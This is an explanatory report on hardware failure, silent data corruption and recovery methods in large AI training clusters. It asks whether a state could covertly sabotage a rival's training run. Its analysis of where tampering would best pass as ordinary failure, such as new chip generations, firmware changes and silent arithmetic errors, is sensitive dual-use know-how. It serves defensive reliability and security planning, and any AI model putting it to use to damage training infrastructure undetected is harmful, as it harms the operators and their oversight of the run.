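# Hardware Failure, Silent Data Corruption and the Limits of Covert Sabotage in Large AI Training Runs

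## How a training run depends on its hardware, and what sabotage could do to it

Large AI models acquire their abilities in a training run, a single computation that runs on thousands of specialised processors at once for weeks or months. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for drawing images that also suit the matrix multiplications inside neural networks. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later clusters, which have up to 100,000 GPUs and span several buildings.

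Some hardware is always failing in a collection of machines this large. Chips die, cables degrade, and occasionally a processor returns a wrong answer without any sign of error, which engineers call silent data corruption (SDC). Because machines fail every day for innocent reasons, a hostile government might cause additional failures and hope they pass for ordinary ones. It is uncertain whether a government could do this undetected, and whether the sabotage would do much damage, since operators already plan for failures. Both depend on how a training run uses its hardware.

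### One training step

A training run repeats the same round of work, called a training step, a few hundred thousand times. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the AI company Hugging Face, gives a small example in which 512 GPUs each hold a complete copy of the model and split 1,024 passages of text, two per GPU. Each passage is about 4,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

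The GPU runs its passages through its copy of the model, layer by layer, and predicts each next token. It then compares the predictions with the real text to compute the loss, a number that measures the model's prediction error. Operators watch the loss throughout the run. It should fall quickly at first and then slowly, with a good deal of jitter. After computing the loss, the GPU works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) that would reduce the loss.

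Because each GPU has read different text, each arrives at a different gradient. The GPUs therefore pool their results over the network, in an exchange that engineers call an all-reduce, and all of them receive the same average. For N copies of the model, with g₁ as the gradient from copy 1 and so on, the average is

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Every copy then updates its own parameters with ḡ using the same rule, called the optimizer. The copies were identical before the step, so they are identical after it.

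A single training step changes the model very little. By the *Playbook*'s figures, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model on 14 trillion tokens at about 60 million per step, which makes some 230,000 steps. An ordinary step on Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster takes about 20 seconds, so that many steps would take about 54 days.

The example leaves out the fact that a large model does not fit on one chip. GPU memory, the fast memory beside the processor, has to hold the parameters, the gradients, the optimizer's running records and the intermediate results of the computation. For a model of 405 billion parameters, the *Playbook* puts everything except the intermediate results at 6,480 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 81 chips. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online book from Google DeepMind,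 calculates that a single 96-gigabyte chip could train a model of roughly 9 billion parameters at most.

Engineers divide each copy of the model among a group of chips. They assign different layers to different chips or split the matrices within a layer, and often do both. In a large run, each GPU exchanges intermediate results with the rest of its group throughout a training step. At the end of the step, it averages gradients with the chips that hold the same part of the model in other groups.

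### How one bad chip reaches the whole run

In ordinary data-parallel training, the gradient average needs a contribution from every group of chips, as *SPARe* (2026) points out, so the loss of any one group interrupts the job. Each group needs all of its chips to finish its share, so one failed GPU leaves all the others idle.

To recover, all the machines load the latest checkpoint, a copy of the training state that the software saves periodically, and repeat any steps they had done since. Restarting is slow at scale because tens of thousands of GPUs must also rebuild their network connections. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 GPUs would meet a failure every 18 minutes and that a full restart could take 10 minutes. That leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Engineers call this share of machine time spent on useful training goodput. The same team got 95–97%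 from a run on about 32,000 GPUs, so the loss grows steeply with size if all the machines have to restart together.

GPU memory was the most common cause of interruptions in that 32,000-GPU run, at 23%. Bits in memory sometimes flip, so manufacturers add an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the memory detect and repair most flips. When an error can't be repaired, the hardware reports it and the job halts. Firmware, the low-level software that operates a device, also caused interruptions. A firmware bug switched some of the solid-state drives to read-only mode during the run. Firmware matters for sabotage too, because changing it can disable or alter a device that has no physical defect.

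A slow chip is harder to spot than a dead one. At each gradient exchange, every GPU has to wait for the slowest, which engineers call a straggler, the subject of *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025). The network can cause the same delay even when every chip is working properly. For large gradients, the GPUs usually form a ring in which each sends the same volume of data. If one server's link loses part of its capacity, traffic backs up there and every healthy GPU slows to the pace of that link, as *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) explains. If one server needs 21 seconds for work that the others finish in 20, and nobody replaces it, every step takes 21 seconds and the 54-day run ends almost three days late.

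Slow machines also tend to send no error code. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of a 504-GPU cluster, reports that operators repeatedly had to exclude servers that had slowed down. Because they had no tools to time each step, they could identify these servers only by noticing that some training sessions ran slower than others. According to *GUARD*, a 2026 paper on finding slow machines, standard health checks are of limited help because they mostly test whether a machine works correctly, not whether it runs at full speed.

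A chip can also finish on time but return a wrong number. If the gradient from one of N copies contains an error e, the average is off by e/N, and every copy applies that average. Averaging therefore shrinks the error but spreads it to every copy. With 512 copies, an error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.00002, which is usually lost in the normal variation from training on different text at each step. An error of a million still shifts the average by about 2,000, while ordinary gradient values are well below 1. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) accordingly describes outcomes ranging from something like harmless numerical noise to sudden jumps in the loss and runs that stop improving.

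These silent errors differ from crashes, in which the program stops abnormally, and from detected unrecoverable errors, in which the hardware or software catches a fault and ends the job. Both of those failures alert the operator at once, whereas silent corruption gives no immediate sign, according to *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ECC offers little protection because it guards stored data, and the errors traced in that study did not come from memory. Other parts of a chip may have no comparable check, as the Amazon study *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes.

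The loss is also an unreliable warning sign, because its normal fluctuations can mask the error, according to *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Restarting from a checkpoint, the standard remedy for a dead chip, can fail too, because a checkpoint saved after the error contains it. Engineers at Meta wrote on the company's blog in 2025 that such faults create an "illusion of progress".

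### What counts as hardware sabotage

Hardware sabotage is deliberate tampering with chips, boards, firmware or supporting equipment, such as cooling, power supply or network gear, to make them fail, slow down or compute wrongly. The definition depends on what the attacker alters, so it includes changing a board's firmware remotely.

Sabotage, like an accident, can stop a training run, slow it, or make it compute wrong numbers. There seem to be no other possibilities, because the rest of the cluster relies on a chip only for results, and a chip can fail to deliver a result, deliver it late, or deliver a wrong one. A saboteur can combine these effects or choose their timing. One reason to distinguish them is that a stoppage is the easiest to notice and wrong arithmetic the hardest.

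Several other attacks on AI projects often come up in the same discussions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply three headings from information security to AI, which help to sort these attacks. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, and stealing a finished model breaches it but leaves the training run untouched. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the system. Their main concern here is poisoned training data, text that an attacker plants so that the model learns something harmful. Poisoning needs no access to the hardware and works on chips that compute perfectly. Availability means that the system runs when its owner needs it, and their example of a breach is a flood of network traffic that knocks out a data centre.

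Hardware sabotage can attack either the availability of a training run or the integrity of the model. Stopping or slowing a run attacks its availability, which Banerjee and Aarne consider well defended because outages cost companies money, giving them a strong reason to invest in reliability. Corrupting the arithmetic attacks the model's integrity, which they think gets too little attention. Bombing a data centre or openly striking its power plant would also stop a run, but the attacker would not be trying to make it look like an accident.

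In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a government that fears a rival's lead in AI will sabotage the rival's projects, covertly at first, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter reckless projects on all sides. The covert measures they list include attacks that make GPUs fail more often, and they think the unpredictability of training would help hide many such attacks. Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage by states unlikely at current levels of AI capability but plausible once AI becomes central to weapons.

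### Hidden or noticed, harmful or absorbed

The effect of an act of sabotage depends on whether anyone notices it and whether the operator's ordinary routines keep it from doing harm.

Sabotage can stay hidden even when the fault it causes, such as a crash, is obvious. If an operator finds a sabotaged GPU, removes it and records the failure as wear and tear, the sabotage is still hidden.

Sabotage does harm if it delays the finished model long enough to matter to a rival, or makes the model worse than it would have been. It is absorbed if it leads only to a restart, the use of a spare server or an afternoon's work for someone, because the operator had already allowed for such losses when planning for ordinary failures.

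| | Absorbed | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden** | The operator replaces a few more parts than usual and finishes about on time. The saboteur has used up access and effort for nothing. | The run finishes late or the model turns out worse, and the operator blames bad luck, a poor batch of chips or its own software. |
| **Noticed** | The operator removes the tampered parts, learns that a rival has access and closes the gap. | The run suffers, and the victim can accuse, retaliate or start again on clean equipment. |

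Only sabotage that is both hidden and harmful serves a covert saboteur. A state that wants to show what it can do might accept being noticed, but that is a different policy, and the state would risk retaliation.

The two conditions conflict. A few extra crashes attract little attention but also waste little time, while constant crashes lead engineers to look for a common cause. Errors in the arithmetic might avoid this trade-off for a while, since they need not interrupt the run, but their effects can be caught when the model is tested at the end. Banerjee and Aarne think an attack that merely makes a model less capable is fairly easy to detect with performance monitoring and standard capability tests. However, an operator could not tell from a poor score whether the hardware, the data or a bad design decision was responsible, and one who picks the wrong explanation may repeat the run on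 the same machines.

An act of sabotage can also move from one cell of the table to another. Tampering that nobody suspects in March may be discovered in June, when a laboratory takes apart a failed board. The discovery prevents further harm from that tampering but doesn't recover the time already lost. Defenders therefore need to estimate how much harm can build up before someone finds the cause.

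## How often hardware fails in large training clusters

How easily sabotage could go unnoticed depends first on how often training clusters fail for ordinary reasons, and few operators publish enough data to show this. The best-documented case is still Meta's Llama 3 run of 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for work such as upgrading firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected.

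### What stopped the Llama 3 run

The engineers sorted the 419 unexpected interruptions by cause:

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance on a server | 32 |
| Small memories inside the GPU chip | 19 |
| The GPU's built-in control processor | 17 |
| Network cards | 7 |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 |
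| Silent data corruption | 6 |
| GPU cooling contact and temperature sensors | 6 |
| Everything else (drives, power supplies, chassis, CPUs and so on) | 16 |

Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware fault in about 78% of the 419 interruptions. Its published percentages don't quite match its counts. Meta attributes 30.1% of interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. All GPU faults together account for 58.7% of interruptions by the percentages and 64% by the counts, so GPUs caused most interruptions either way. Silent data corruption caused only six, though that count can include only errors that someone detected.

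Rare causes of failure are also informative to a defender. Power supplies stopped the run three times in 54 days, so 20 such failures would immediately look odd, while 20 more faulty GPUs would add about 14% to an already large count.

Papers that cite this run give different failure rates because they count different interruptions. The 54 days contain 1,296 hours, so the 466 interruptions averaged one every 2.8 hours, and the 419 unexpected ones averaged one every 3.1 hours. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on software that keeps training going through interruptions, gives a mean time to failure of 2.7 hours, so it seems to count planned stops as failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) uses the 419 unexpected interruptions and gives one failure every three hours.

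The lower count, which excludes planned stops, is more useful for studying sabotage because staff know about those stops in advance. Planned maintenance still matters because that is when people work on the machines and install new firmware. The Llama 3 run had 47 planned stops in 54 days, or almost one a day.

### From 16,000 GPUs to 100,000

Engineers compare clusters of different sizes using GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. The Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs for 1,296 hours, or about 21.2 million GPU-hours. It had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one per 50,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would run for almost six years on average before interrupting a job.

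If any fault stops the whole job, and if every chip fails at the same rate independently of the others, the average time between interruptions is

T = H / N

where H is the number of GPU-hours per interruption and N is the number of GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, T is 50,700 / 100,000, which is 0.51 hours or about 30 minutes.

The formula's weak assumption is that the failure rate per chip is constant. *TrainMover* also cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. By the formula, a job 16 times as large should fail about every half hour, but the Llama 3 run, which was that size, went about three hours between interruptions.

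Failure rates also differ between Meta's research clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two of them over 11 months and reports 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days in one and 2.34 in the other. A server-day is one server running for one day. Each server has eight GPUs, so 1,000 server-days are 192,000 GPU-hours, and the two rates can be compared with the others on that basis.

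The oldest figure here is from Meta's training of its earlier OPT model on 992 GPUs, which was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The newest is from Salpekar and colleagues, who counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on their run of about 32,000 GPUs. The conversions below assume eight GPUs per server for that run too.

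| Cluster | GPU-hours per interruption | Time between interruptions on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| OPT run, 992 GPUs | 8,300 at most | 5 minutes |
| Meta research cluster with more failures | 29,500 | 18 minutes |
| Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Meta research cluster with fewer failures | 82,100 | 49 minutes |
| Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs | 83,500 | 50 minutes |

The operators did not all count the same events, so small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones matter. Salpekar and colleagues expected 18 minutes between failures on 100,000 GPUs, which matches the failure rate of the worse research cluster. Their own 32,000-GPU run did almost three times better than that rate. Anyone planning a run of this size has to choose among estimates that differ this much even without sabotage.

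The failure rate also varied widely around its average, from 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days during the 11 months that Kokolis and colleagues studied. Twice the worse cluster's average would still fall within that range.

### Why the rate per chip changes

Hardware tends to fail most when it is new, less often after that, and then more often again as it ages. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, after its shape. The early part of the curve is steep in AI clusters because each generation of chips also brings new wiring, cooling and firmware, and the operator has no experience with any of it.

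Meta used Prometheus, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of GPUs in New Albany, Ohio, to train its Muse models. When Meta first deployed the cluster, it had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews that relayed a story The Register published on 20 October 2026. A year later Meta had cut that to about 11, and it is aiming for two. At the Llama 3 rate, 8,000 GPUs would have about four interruptions a day.

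These interruptions include nearly anything that forces the job to stop and go back to a checkpoint, not just broken chips. Many of the problems came from the links between GPUs. In the H100 generation, eight GPUs shared one fast internal network, while in Prometheus 72 do. The connections are longer and number more than 600,000, and according to ServerNews, even a small drop in signal quality made links repeatedly disconnect and recover.

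Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions while training its Muse Wonder models, and more than 54,000 after later changes that included firmware fixes. Interruptions were less frequent than the eleven a day on 8,000 GPUs in the other account, which is one per about 17,500 GPU-hours, so the two accounts must cover different periods or count different events.

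If the higher figure is right, Meta has brought a new generation of hardware only back to roughly the Llama 3 rate. Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs. If each failure still halted the whole job, a job using all of them would stop about every three minutes, which is why Meta has worked so hard to keep failures local.

More than 11% of the GPUs in Meta's Prometheus cluster have failed or are sitting idle, but nearly all of these are spares. Meta runs only 64 GPUs in each group of 72 and keeps the other eight, or 11.1%, ready to take over. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many chips are broken, although a company would be unlikely to leave one GPU in nine idle if it expected few failures.

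Chips also wear out with age. Meta reported in 2025 that a device may start to fail computational checks only after months of use. Some machines that are healthy at the start of a long training run can therefore become faulty before it ends.

Operators also reduce the failure rate as they gain experience. In the Llama 3 run, faulty GPUs were the largest cause of unexpected interruptions. In the later 32,000-GPU run, they ranked fourth, at 7.4%. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to fixes for particular faults and a policy of quickly isolating GPUs that misbehave. That policy would also remove some sabotaged chips, even if no one suspected sabotage.

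### Faults without a known cause

Operators often don't find out why a training job was interrupted. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) distinguishes explicit failures, which leave an error message or exit code, from implicit failures, in which a job hangs, slows down or trains strangely. The root causes of implicit failures are often hard to find. Over three months, the company's systems detected 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures, according to Borrill, so about one failure in seven was implicit. ByteDance's staff also stopped jobs by hand 9,582 times, mostly to change the code or test new settings.

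Borrill presents the failure counts alongside a single run on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of its time training. The counts cannot all come from that run, because it would then have failed every three minutes. The ByteDance paper's tally of incidents covers every language-model training job on the company's platform. Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the counts without the total GPU-hours for those jobs. The counts do show the mix of clear faults, unclear faults and deliberate restarts that an investigator would have to sort through.

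Even a successful repair can leave the cause unknown. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. When monitoring software flags a machine, Google takes it offline and stress-tests it for many hours. If the machine fails, a diagnostic program has to identify the faulty part among more than 100 replaceable ones. A technician then reseats the part (takes it out and plugs it back in) or replaces it, and the tests start again. For a suspected CPU fault, the technician first reseats the CPU, then replaces it, and finally replaces the motherboard.

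Repair ends when the machine passes its tests, whether or not anyone has found the cause. If a technician reseats several parts at once and the machine recovers, even experts reviewing the records struggle to tell which part was at fault. The records of a tampered machine could easily look the same.

Google built HardwareDx, a neural network, to identify the faulty part more often. It takes in a map of the machine's parts, test results, sensor readings and error logs, and estimates how likely each part is to be faulty. Google tested it against its older system, which scores each possible fault using many hundreds of rules that engineers maintain. Google randomly assigned machines to one system or the other and compared how long repairs took.

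Average downtime fell by 18.3% over 225 repairs of H100 machines and by 16.1% over 2,567 repairs of machines with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The H100 result is much less certain, with a standard error of 7.6 percentage points against 2.6 for the TPU result.

The older rules' performance is more relevant to sabotage. They automatically diagnosed 83% of the H100 cases and 73% of the TPU cases, and HardwareDx raised those shares to 94% and 83%. Both systems did worse on new hardware. When Google began to offer Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, the rules correctly identified the faulty parts in about 60% of cases and HardwareDx in 72%. Four months later HardwareDx had reached 94%.

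So a wrong diagnosis is most likely in the first months of a new chip generation, when failures are also most frequent. Much frontier training runs on chips at about that stage, because developers want the newest ones.

Hardware faults are hard to diagnose partly because a fault in one place often shows up in another. Wen and colleagues mention power problems that disrupt the network switches connected to the same machine. Meta has warned that the complexity of the network leads engineers to blame the wrong component, and that AI chips provide less diagnostic data than CPUs. Some faults also depend on load or temperature and disappear when a technician tests the machine under milder conditions. Kokolis and colleagues found misleading symptoms in Meta's research clusters too, as well as failures they could not explain.

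HardwareDx is also limited because it examines each machine separately, on the assumption that faults stay inside one chassis. This works for ordinary breakdowns, but it would handle a defect shared by 20 machines as 20 separate repairs, and someone would have to compare the records to see a pattern.

### Failures that arrive together

Failures often have a common cause, which violates the scaling formula's other assumption, that chips fail independently. In the 32,000-GPU run, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions in one category to seven of roughly 4,000 servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. Kokolis and colleagues call such servers "lemon nodes". A driver bug and bursts of failing network links also account for some of the spikes in failures in their 11-month record.

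Updates are a likely source of bursts of failures because they put the same change on thousands of machines within days. A training job depends on firmware for the AI chips, firmware for the controllers that manage each server, network software and drivers, each with its own version. Vashishtha (2026), an engineer who runs such updates, writes in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* that his team runs a release on test machines for several days, then sends it out region by region over about two weeks.

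Failures that cluster during an update can be unrelated to it. Six days into one firmware rollout, the automation halted the process because too many servers in one zone had rebooted badly. Those servers had already been stuck for hours on a known hardware fault, which the reboot exposed, but the team first thought the new firmware had broken them. The team changed the check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy, resumed the rollout, and finished nine days later. An investigator could similarly mistake existing faults for sabotage, or blame a bad release for the effects of earlier tampering.

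Errors can also appear only when components run together, even if each component passes its own tests. In another release that Vashishtha describes, new firmware lowered the power limit of each AI chip so that a full rack would stay within its power budget. The firmware team expected and accepted that the chips would slow down, but did not tell anyone in charge of the performance tests. Each component passed its own checks, and the slowdown was found only when a standard training benchmark on the whole system took 5% longer per step. The team went back to the previous version, losing three days.

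The benchmark caught a change that came through the normal release process, but it would have missed the same change if someone had made it later on machines already in service.

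## How training runs survive crashes and slow machines

Operators of large clusters can't prevent most failures, so they put much of their effort into recovering quickly. An extra crash, whether an accident or sabotage, delays the run by the time it takes to get back to where it was.

### From a crash back to training

A standard recovery has five steps:

1. Monitoring software detects that the job has stopped.
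2. The software or an engineer identifies the faulty server and removes it from the job.
3. A spare server takes its place.
4. All the servers reconnect to each other and load the latest checkpoint.
5. The job repeats the training steps it had done since that checkpoint.

Just detecting a crash can take minutes. If a GPU crashes during a gradient exchange, the others keep waiting for its data. In *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of recovery methods, they waited until a timer in PyTorch, a widely used training framework, ran out after 600 seconds. The timer then killed the waiting programs before the recovery software could record a restart. In the 100,000-GPU system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, Meta set the limit at 60 seconds, about three ordinary training steps.

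Identifying the faulty server is difficult because one stuck GPU soon stalls all the others. Meta collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, and a program uses them to map which GPUs are waiting for which. The GPU at the end of each chain of waiting GPUs is the one holding up the job. To test the program, Meta's engineers caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs of a few hundred GPUs. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the rest, it produced a short list that included the right one, usually because either the sender or the receiver of some data could have been at fault.

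Kokolis and colleagues describe how the scheduler in Meta's research clusters automatically puts an interrupted job back in the queue. If a bad server caused the crash and nobody has diagnosed and removed it, the job can land on it again and crash repeatedly.

The remaining steps get slower as the job grows. Salpekar and colleagues timed them on up to 98,000 GPUs. Finding a replacement took up to five minutes when the job released all its GPUs and requested new ones, and much less when a few servers were already on standby. Opening the network connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software had to load data and compile code. Together, these steps account for the 10 minutes a full restart can take. The breakdown is approximate because the team couldn't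 repeat experiments of this size and some of the times vary a lot between attempts.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating the work done since the last one after a crash. Engineers balance the two with the Young-Daly rule, named after John Young, who published a first version in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006.

Let T be the time between checkpoints, C the time it takes to save one, and R the time it takes to restart after a failure. M is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average time that the whole cluster runs before something interrupts the job. Saving then takes up a share C/T of the running time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it wipes out half an interval of work, T/2, once every M. Each failure also costs R. The total is

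lost share = C/T + T/(2M) + R/M

A short interval makes C/T large, and a long one makes T/(2M) large. The restart term doesn't depend on T. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives −C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so the best interval is

T = √(2CM)

At this interval the job spends as much time saving checkpoints as repeating lost work. Each takes a share √(C/(2M)), and the total becomes

lost share = √(2C/M) + R/M

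Two hypothetical systems illustrate the effect of recovery speed. The slow one takes a minute to save a checkpoint and 10 minutes to restart, while the fast one takes 5 seconds to save and one minute to restart.

| System | Time between failures | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeating | Lost to restarting | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10.5% | 5.6% | 16% |
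| Slow | 1 hour | 11 minutes | 18.3% | 16.7% | 35% |
| Fast | 3 hours | 5.5 minutes | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Fast | 1 hour | 3.2 minutes | 5.3% | 1.7% | 7% |

If failures become three times as frequent, a run takes about 29% longer to finish on the slow system and less than 4% longer on the fast one. The harm a saboteur can do with a given number of extra crashes therefore depends mainly on how quickly the victim recovers. The saboteur may not know the recovery speed, and the victim can improve it.

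The square root also helps the defender, because failures that are four times as frequent only double the time lost to saving and repeating work. The time lost to restarts, however, grows in direct proportion to the number of failures, so an operator who expects many crashes gains most by restarting faster.

Operators don't need an exact value for M either. Suppose the slow system's operator chose a 19-minute interval based on one failure every three hours, and failures then start to come every hour. Keeping that interval would lose 38% of the time, and switching to the new best interval would lose 35%.

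The rule breaks down when failures come almost as fast as the job can recover. Salpekar and colleagues estimated 44% useful time on 100,000 GPUs, but they subtracted only the time spent on restarts, not on saving checkpoints or repeating lost work, so the real share would be lower. *SPARe* simulated a harsher case in which restarts took up most of the time. A job that relied on checkpoints alone completed at most a few steps in the time other methods needed to finish training.

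### Faster checkpoints and standby machines

Operators shorten C by having each GPU first copy its share of the training state into nearby memory, which is faster than writing terabytes to permanent storage. Other software can then move the copy to storage while training continues. Meta's Prometheus cluster saves checkpoints to several tiers of storage, according to ServerNews.

Saving checkpoints now takes almost no time away from training. Quirk, Lennie, Ardestani and colleagues (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, present the model Meta uses to plan its clusters. They assume that a checkpoint interrupts training for 50 milliseconds and that the job saves one every 250 seconds. For a pause that short, the Young-Daly rule gives an interval of about 14 seconds, less than one ordinary training step. Something other than the pause must therefore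 limit how often the job saves, presumably the time the data takes to reach storage.

With a checkpoint every 250 seconds, a failure erases about two minutes of work on average. Quirk and colleagues allow one minute to detect the failure and six more to restart the job, so detection and restart together take over three times as long as repeating the lost steps.

A job can restart faster, in 88 seconds according to *Leto* (2026), if its checkpoints are kept in other machines' memory and a spare server is already warmed up. At the failure rate the paper projects, about one every 14 minutes, these recoveries would still take up about 10.6% of the time. Leto's own method restarts the job in place on the surviving hardware, and for some kinds of failure it doesn't need to go back to a checkpoint.

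Spare machines let a job restart at full size without waiting for repairs, which take far longer than the restart itself. In a model by Quirk and colleagues, repairing a server takes 24 hours on average. The modelled cluster has 73,728 GPUs in 1,024 racks, with 72 GPUs on 36 trays in each rack. Each tray fails about once in 20,000 hours, and each rack has a fault that disables all of it about once in 10,000 hours. At these rates, a job on the whole cluster would stop about every half hour, and about 44 trays and two or three entire racks would be under repair at any time.

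If a job needs all 72 GPUs in a rack, one broken tray takes the whole rack out of use, so the operator has to keep 8.6% of the racks as spares. If the job needs only 64 GPUs per rack and keeps eight in reserve, 1.4% is enough, because most failures never spread beyond the rack. But the eight reserve GPUs sit idle, and the share of GPU time that went into training was almost the same under both plans, at 68.8% without spares inside the rack and 68.5% with them. The plan with eight spares still came out about 2% ahead, because the idle GPUs left more electrical power for the other 64, which ran 3.4% faster.

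Under that plan, spares take up roughly 12.5% of the cluster's GPU time, and failures, checkpoints and waiting take up about 19%. Meta checked these results against a separate simulator and found a difference of less than 1%, but both sets of results depend on assumed failure rates.

Meta measured higher goodput on Prometheus than the model predicts. Lee and colleagues report that goodput for the Muse Wonder models was above 85% during pre-training, the long first phase on general text, and above 90% during reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The reinforcement learning figures probably leave out the spare GPUs, since keeping eight of every 72 GPUs idle would by itself limit goodput to less than 89%.

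Goodput doesn't depend only on the size of a training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a goodput of 77.0% for training Beam, an open model, on only 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and 92.3% after its developers fixed problems along the way. Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs reached 95–97%. An operator's experience with its own hardware and recovery software seems to matter at least as much as the number of chips that can fail.

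### Training on without the failed group

All these methods still stop every GPU when one fails. The alternative, called elastic training, is to let the healthy groups of chips continue and bring the failed group back later. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, which Salpekar and colleagues cite, describes a system that automatically continues with fewer "slices", or groups of linked chips, after a local failure.

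*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, points out that elastic training still pauses the whole job while the system detects the fault and reorganises the remaining chips. Meta and Google have each developed a way to shorten or avoid this pause.

Meta's method divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica has to rebuild. The others determine which replicas are healthy, open new connections among themselves and continue training. Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but every replica needs memory for a full copy of the training state, so Meta settled on this range.

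Bringing a replica back is harder, because the others keep training while it loads their latest state. Meta solves this by having the returning replica contribute a gradient of zeros. Suppose the healthy replicas are about to start step 100. While they run that step, the returning replica copies the training state that one of them had at the end of step 99. At the end of step 100, it contributes zeros, which add nothing to the total, and receives the others' combined gradient. It applies this gradient to the copied state and ends up with exactly the same parameters as the rest. The copying has to finish within a step of about 20 seconds, so thousands of GPUs fetch their parts directly from their counterparts in healthy replicas.

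Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 GPUs in 12 replicas by deliberately killing one replica. The run stalled for about three minutes, then continued on the other 11 with no loss of speed per GPU. When the missing replica rejoined, the run stalled again for about 100 seconds. Of the initial three minutes, 45 seconds came from equipment that smooths sudden changes in power use and 45 from a software bug. The team has fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power delay.

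Meta puts the total stall per failure at three minutes, down from 10. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and the replica takes 10 minutes to recover, the run has 8 minutes at full strength and 7 on 11 of its 12 replicas:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This compares with 44% for restarting everything. (The paper prints 11/18 where the calculation needs 11/12.) However, the stalls total three minutes only if both fixes work, and the team had not yet repeated the test at full size. The stalls the team measured total about 4 minutes 40 seconds, which gives 72% by the same calculation.

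Dropping replicas also changes how much text each step covers, which might harm the model. The team tested this by training models with three billion active parameters on 256 GPUs and 500 billion tokens, repeatedly removing up to three replicas at once for as long as 4,000 steps. The loss and test scores fluctuated more for a while but ended indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run. Lowering the learning rate, the size of each update, while replicas were missing smoothed out the fluctuation. Nobody has repeated the comparison at 100,000 GPUs, where training the same model twice would be extremely expensive.

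Google's Decoupled DiLoCo gives up more of the coordination between groups. Each group, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model for many steps without exchanging gradients with the others. Periodically, a central program collects one portion of the model from the learners, combines their changes and sends the result back. It waits only for a minimum number of learners to report, plus a short grace period if time allows. It leaves out any that have failed or fallen behind. The learners never wait for the program or for each other. A learner that has been offline receives the updates it missed and resumes training.

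The copies therefore drift apart between exchanges, which ordinary training never allows. Google found that the resulting models performed comparably to conventionally trained ones on text and image tasks. It ran those experiments on the order of a thousand real chips and modelled the effect of failures on far larger clusters by simulation:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
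|---|---|---|---|
| One group, stops completely at each failure | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group, continues with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 8 independent learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 independent learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

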